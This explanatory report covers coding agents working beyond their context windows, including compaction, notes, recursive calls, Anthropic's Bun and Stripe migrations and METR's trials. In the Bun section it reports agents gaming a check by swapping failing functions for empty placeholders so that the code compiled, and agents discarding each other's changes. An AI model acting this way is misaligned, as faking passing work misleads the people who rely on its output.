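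Every model scored low on consistency with earlier turns, at 0.32 to 0.37. This score combines referring correctly to files and functions from earlier in the session with staying on topic. Models with windows of 128,000 tokens scored higher than models with windows of a million. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' architecture, but the harness compressed old files and turns well before any window was full, so its summaries may have caused the low scores instead.

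The sessions were also shorter than the limit suggests. Agents averaged 10 to 22 turns, depending on the model. The projects had a median of 5,800 lines and a maximum of 41,000. Salesforce's summary of the benchmark, *Beyond 100K Tokens*, equates a million tokens with about 300,000 lines, which is several times too many at 10 to 20 tokens a line.

A test with a stricter measure of success produced much less favourable results. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 office tasks, such as collecting every final exam from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. A script checked whether the result was exactly right. The researchers kept the instructions the same while increasing the data from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

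| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, so part of the last column exceeds its limit, but most of its decline came earlier. Some of that decline comes from extra work, because more data means more courses to check, and one omission fails the whole task. Above 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped increasing their number of tool calls, even though there was more to read. The agents also forgot instructions and slightly altered facts they had found. An agent would probably have similar trouble if it had to check every call to `convert`, though an exact search would help more there than when searching emails.

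### The cost of carrying everything

Keeping the whole session in the window is the simplest way to avoid losing anything, but the model has to process it all again at every request. Eisele, in *More Context, More Cost?*, works through a session of 20 requests. The first has 10,000 input tokens, and each later one adds another 10,000. The last request contains 200,000 tokens. The total is:

10,000 + 20,000 + … + 200,000 = 2.1 million

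At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million tokens, the input alone costs $4.20. A session twice as long would send 8.2 million tokens, almost four times as many.

Caching lowers the bill because the provider stores its processing of the unchanged part of the prompt and charges less to reuse it. Only 200,000 of the 2.1 million tokens are new, so if repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input would cost $0.78. But a cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a harness that edits or shortens old messages loses some of the saving.

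A harness can also use less of the window than the model accepts. Codex has its own settings for this, and Eisele notes that the defaults in his installation may differ from those in other accounts. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the size of Codex's default window or a reason for it. Price may be one reason. At Astra's standard rate of $10 per million input tokens, a single request with 900,000 tokens costs $9 before caching, and an agent may make dozens of requests in a session. Accuracy would have been a good reason to limit the window with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often picked the wrong passage in the longest MRCR tests, but it is a weaker reason with Astra.

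### Compaction, notes and searchable history

A larger context window keeps the exact text of a session for longer, but once the session outgrows the window or becomes too expensive, the harness has to leave something out.

One way to do so is compaction. In the harness that Qiu and colleagues built, it works as follows:

1. At 40% of the window, the harness shortens files that the agent hasn't opened in the last five turns. It keeps the names of functions and their parameters but drops the code inside them.
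2. At 60%, the model summarises the conversation, apart from the first two turns and the last three. The summary covers the task, actions, results, next steps and important names, and takes up a quarter to a tenth of the space.
3. At 95%, the harness keeps only the last two turns, the current state of the project and the three most recently used files.

In Eisele's example, replacing the first 100,000 tokens with a 10,000-token summary after the tenth request would cut the total from 2.1 million tokens to about 1.3 million, including the request that writes the summary.

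The model risks losing important details because it must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need, as a recurrent network does. "Checked the converter" is a reasonable summary of reading the converter's definition, but it leaves out `half_even`. OpenAI's examples of such omissions are why a fix failed and how a component behaves. Losses also accumulate when the harness summarises earlier summaries. If each round has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only a 59% chance of surviving five rounds.

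Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 with and without compaction in *Recursive Language Models*. On multiple-choice questions about code repositories, compaction raised GPT-5's score from 24% to 58% and its average cost from $0.13 to $1.31. Part of the gain came from repositories that didn't fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. On a task that required comparing pairs of entries in a 32,000-token list, compaction left the score at 0.1 out of 100, because no short summary can preserve every pair.

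An agent can instead write notes to a file and read them again later. A note can hold an exact value, such as the old rounding rule, and later rounds of compaction don't change it. The agent still has to recognise that a fact is worth noting, and a wrong note can mislead it for the rest of the project. When Anthropic tested notes with the card game Slay the Spire, files that lasted between attempts improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. The company didn't publish the underlying scores with this comparison, and a game is a poor stand-in for a codebase, but the result suggests that the benefit of notes depends heavily on how well a model writes and uses them.

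Codex began combining notes with search in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. The agent keeps notes when it moves to a new window, and it can still search the earlier windows, including the results of its tool calls. If the notes leave out `half_even`, the agent can search its history for "rounding" and find the definition. Nothing is lost permanently, but the agent has to realise that something is missing and choose a search term that matches. OpenAI introduced the feature as an experiment and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The launch results include no comparison of Codex with and without the feature, so its effect is unknown.

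### Sub-agents and recursive calls

The last remedy divides the text among several model calls, each with its own window. An agent may hand a self-contained job to a sub-agent and receive only the result. Recursive language models, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, let the model write a program that makes such calls. To find every invoice that the new rounding rule could affect, it might work like this:

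1. The harness stores both repositories as one long piece of text in a Python session. The model receives only the length of the text, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reading more.
2. The model writes code that finds every `convert(` and cuts out the function around it.
3. A loop sends each extract to a second model, often a cheaper one, and asks whether the call could affect an invoice.
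4. The program stores the answers. The main model sees only a short part of any printed output, so its own window stays nearly empty.
5. The main model writes code that combines the answers into a final list, which can be longer than its window.

The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with GPT-5 mini answering the smaller calls. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent that had the text in a file. With one level of calls, a model that receives an extract answers directly, while with three levels it can divide the extract further.

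| Method | Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Research in 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million | Counting across a whole list, 131,000 | Comparing pairs, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Text in Python, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
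| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For questions about code, nearly all the benefit came from keeping the text outside the window and reading it selectively. Claude Code with Opus 4.1 improved from 12% to 62% when the researchers put the text in a file instead of the prompt. Agents that work on a repository already read its files this way. Recursive calls helped most when the answer depended on nearly every entry. With one level of recursive calls, a question about code cost $0.11 on average, less than a tenth of the cost of compaction. A few runs in these tests cost far more than the rest.

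Dividing the text also loses context, because each call receives only its extract. If one call receives the billing line and another receives the converter's history, neither can detect the rounding fault. The main model has to identify that the two belong together.

Mistakes can also multiply with each level of calls. Qwen3-Coder scored 66% on the code questions without further calls, 56% with one level and 44% with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors in the programs it wrote, which each new level could repeat. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls, long delays and a sharp increase in the number of tokens when the models used more levels.

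The same method can divide a long chain of reasoning instead of a long text. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many dependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Scores rose on chess problems from 36.6% to 93.0%, but fell on mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and on computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, mathematics recovered to 32.0%, computer science recovered to 46.0%, and the overall score reached 65.6%. GPT-5.2 could solve many of the parts but often needed help finding them.

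## Company reports and trials with working developers

In 2026, Anthropic began reporting that agents had migrated entire codebases, which means moving existing code to a new language, library or set of rules without changing its behaviour. Some of these codebases are far too large for a million-token context window, so the reports are the strongest practical evidence that agents can work without having all the code in context at once.

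### Stripe's migration in a day

The largest codebase in these reports belongs to Stripe. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had completed a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby in a day during early testing at Stripe. The migration would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

Anthropic's announcement has only two sentences on this, and Anthropic doesn't specify what the model changed, how many lines it edited, how Stripe checked the result or who estimated the two months. These details matter because a codebase-wide migration may need very little distant context. For example, an agent adding a rounding rule to every call to `convert` would have to search all the code but understand only a few lines around each call.

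The model could also have read all 50 million lines once. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, but the harness would have to divide the lines among at least 500 context windows. The report therefore shows that the size of a codebase doesn't prevent this kind of work, but not that a model understood 50 million lines.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

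Anthropic has published much more about Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to, or released the same memory twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

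The original code had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, or 5 to 11 million tokens. Up to 64 agents worked on it at once. After 11 days, Bun's existing tests all passed and Sumner merged about a million new lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but says the team would never have spent that year on it and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one.

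The agents processed far more text than the codebase contains. The table uses Fable 5's prices to break down Sumner's total of about $165,000. The cached input amount is the total minus the other two amounts. The last column applies Fable 5.2's lower prices to the same number of tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Cost with Fable 5 | Cost with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 | $47,200 |
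| Repeated input, from the cache | 72 billion | about $71,500 | $14,400 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Total | 78.6 billion | about $165,000 | $89,200 |

The agents' input alone was 7,000 to 15,000 times as long as Bun's original code, and more than 90% of it was text repeated from earlier steps. The agents read Bun in small pieces, and none had all of it in its context window.

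### The six steps

Anthropic has turned the lessons from Bun and a second project into a general process and published a starter kit. The kit is a template, not the instructions that either project used.

Before starting, the team needs tests that can run on both the old and the new program. The old program should pass them, and a deliberately broken version should fail. Bun had an advantage here because its tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. The process then has six steps:

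1. **Write the rules.** The team prepares a rulebook for translating common patterns, a map of which files depend on which, and a list of places where direct translation won't work. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the rules for Bun with Claude.
2. **Try them on a few files.** For Bun, one agent translated three files using the rulebook and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third compared the results and wrote new rules. This exposed two serious problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files. The team throws the trial translations away.
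3. **Translate everything.** Agents work on different files in parallel. For each piece of work, two reviewers look for faults, and the translator marks anything it is unsure about. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the team adds a rule and has the agents translate the affected files again.
4. **Compile.** The compiler produces a list of errors, and agents divide it among themselves.
5. **Run the program.** Agents start with simple commands, group any crashes by cause and fix them.
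6. **Compare behaviour.** Agents run the full tests and investigate each failure by reading both versions of the code. A single process rebuilds the program for all of them, because rebuilding is slow.

Several parts of this process substitute for a view of the whole codebase. The most direct is a table that Sumner had agents prepare before translation began. To translate a piece of data into Rust, an agent has to know which part of the program is responsible for releasing its memory, and the answer may be in a distant file. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the code and recorded the answer after two reviewers had checked it. A translating agent could then look up the answer instead of searching the project. A wrong entry would mislead every agent that used it, which is a good reason to have two reviewers.

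The compiler also does part of the work by checking each call against its definition, wherever that definition is. Some problems only became visible at this stage. The Zig code compiled as one unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust packages, many of which depended on each other in circles. An agent translating one file couldn't have noticed these circles. Sumner ran one group of agents to decide where the affected code should go and another to move it. This revealed about 16,000 more errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents.

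Dividing the work caused its own failures. About two minutes into the main translation, agents that shared a folder began to hide and discard each other's unfinished changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later divided the agents among four copies of the repository. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

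Reviewers could find some faults with very little context. In one case, the new code asked libuv, a widely used library for input and output, to close a connection. Rust immediately freed the connection's memory, although libuv still needed it. The reviewing model received only the changed lines, but recognised that libuv finishes closing a connection later. It had probably learned this in training, which wouldn't cover a company's private converter.

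### Nineteen regressions after a million checks

On Debian Linux, Bun's test suite ran 1,386,826 checks, and the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. After the merge, users and developers still found 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did). The team has fixed all of them.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a line of Zig added a file to a list inside an `assert` call, which checked the result. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with everything inside its brackets. The released program therefore never added the file, and live page updates failed in some React projects, although debug builds worked normally.

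Another regression began with a temporary value. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and the translated Rust code set the block size to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. No later phase did, and the limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The Zig code contained the information needed to correct the value, but no later step connected it to the comment. A longer context window might have helped an agent notice the problem, but a simple search for unfinished work might have helped too.

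Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, though it counts only the ones people have found. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

The 11 days do not include all the work needed for a release. Sumner merged the code on 14 May 2026, and on 8 July the new Bun was still only a public preview. In the meantime, the team completed 11 rounds of security review. Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. His finding shows that Anthropic shipped the code, but not how well it works.

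### A Python program without a ready-made test suite

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. Anthropic reports that hundreds of agents produced the resulting 165,000 lines over a weekend. Building the tool for one platform now takes about two seconds, down from about eight minutes.

This project depended on distant context in a different way, because a Python function can accept any object that has the right operations without declaring them. To find out what a function receives, a programmer may have to look at every call to it. TypeScript normally requires an explicit description of what the function accepts. Krieger's agents translated the code first and then searched for the missing descriptions, while Sumner's agents had collected most of the equivalent facts before translating.

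Krieger also redesigned the program, so he couldn't check it file by file against the original. He had agents complete the whole migration three times, discarding the first two versions after using them to improve the rules. Claude then wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both programs and compared the output. It also designed a larger set of tests and ran them on four successive nights, fixing what failed. The full project therefore probably took longer than a weekend.

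Comparing outputs is a good test because the old program supplies the right answers, but it covers only the inputs that someone tries. A migration like this could itself create the billing fault. In Python, `round(2.125, 2)` gives 2.12, the same as the converter's new default, but the usual TypeScript equivalent, `Math.round(2.125 * 100) / 100`, gives 2.13. Testing seven scenarios would not reveal the difference unless one of them included an exact half-cent.

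### Anthropic's claims for Fable 5.2

Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is a bigger claim than that the model saved time, but it's hard to assess without knowing which migrations these were and how earlier models had failed at them.

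According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can handle loosely defined problems across several repositories and coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. The page also describes the model as more willing to question earlier conclusions, which should help it find causes that previous models missed. In a long session, this could stop an agent from building on its own misreading of the converter. The page gives no measurements of these abilities. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, which supports the general claim of better programming but not the specific claim about several repositories.

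### Why success stories are hard to generalise

One real migration is enough to show that agents can change a codebase larger than their context window, but not how often they succeed. Anthropic sells the models, chose the examples and had its own engineers do most of the work. It mentions ten packages that individual developers migrated within a month, but not how many attempts they abandoned. Anthropic also points out that the worst outcome is now to delete the work and try again. That makes experiments low-risk, but it also means that failed attempts leave little public record.

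Failures sometimes appear in accounts of newer models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a report on Cognition, mentions that an earlier Opus model completed a database migration but introduced a series of subtle bugs. If Cognition had reported only that the model completed the migration, the migration would have sounded like a success.

Migrations also suit agents unusually well. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, the work divides into thousands of similar pieces, and a compiler or test can check most of them. A new billing feature has none of these advantages at the start. Someone has to decide what it should do, and the existing tests don't cover the new behaviour.

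None of these reports includes a measured comparison, either. Sumner's estimate implies that AI saved more than 98% of the engineers' time before the merge, but nobody carried out the same migration by hand.

### METR's randomised trials

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with a comparison group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers recruited had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

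The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers can't explain the result.

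Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This is a reason for caution about estimates such as Sumner's and Stripe's, since people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

Missing context was one of the likely causes. Developers said the models did worse in large, complex repositories and sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code. The models also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. One developer described a line that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, which was hard to explain to the model.

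A larger window would help only with the part of this knowledge that exists in the code or its history. If the company's accountants had agreed by telephone that invoices must round half-cents upwards, no search of either repository would reveal it. The trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing context, because the researchers varied whether developers could use AI, not how much code it received. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest, which could happen even if the AI had complete information.

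The result applies to experts doing short tasks in code they knew very well, so they had the least to gain from a model that could search and explain it. Someone new to the billing repository might have benefited even from the tools of early 2025.

The original study's result also became outdated quickly. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect.

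METR considers the new estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. They probably expected AI to help most with those tasks. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on any one task. A trial of work like Bun's would have both problems in an extreme form, since researchers would have to find engineers willing to spend a year on the version without AI.
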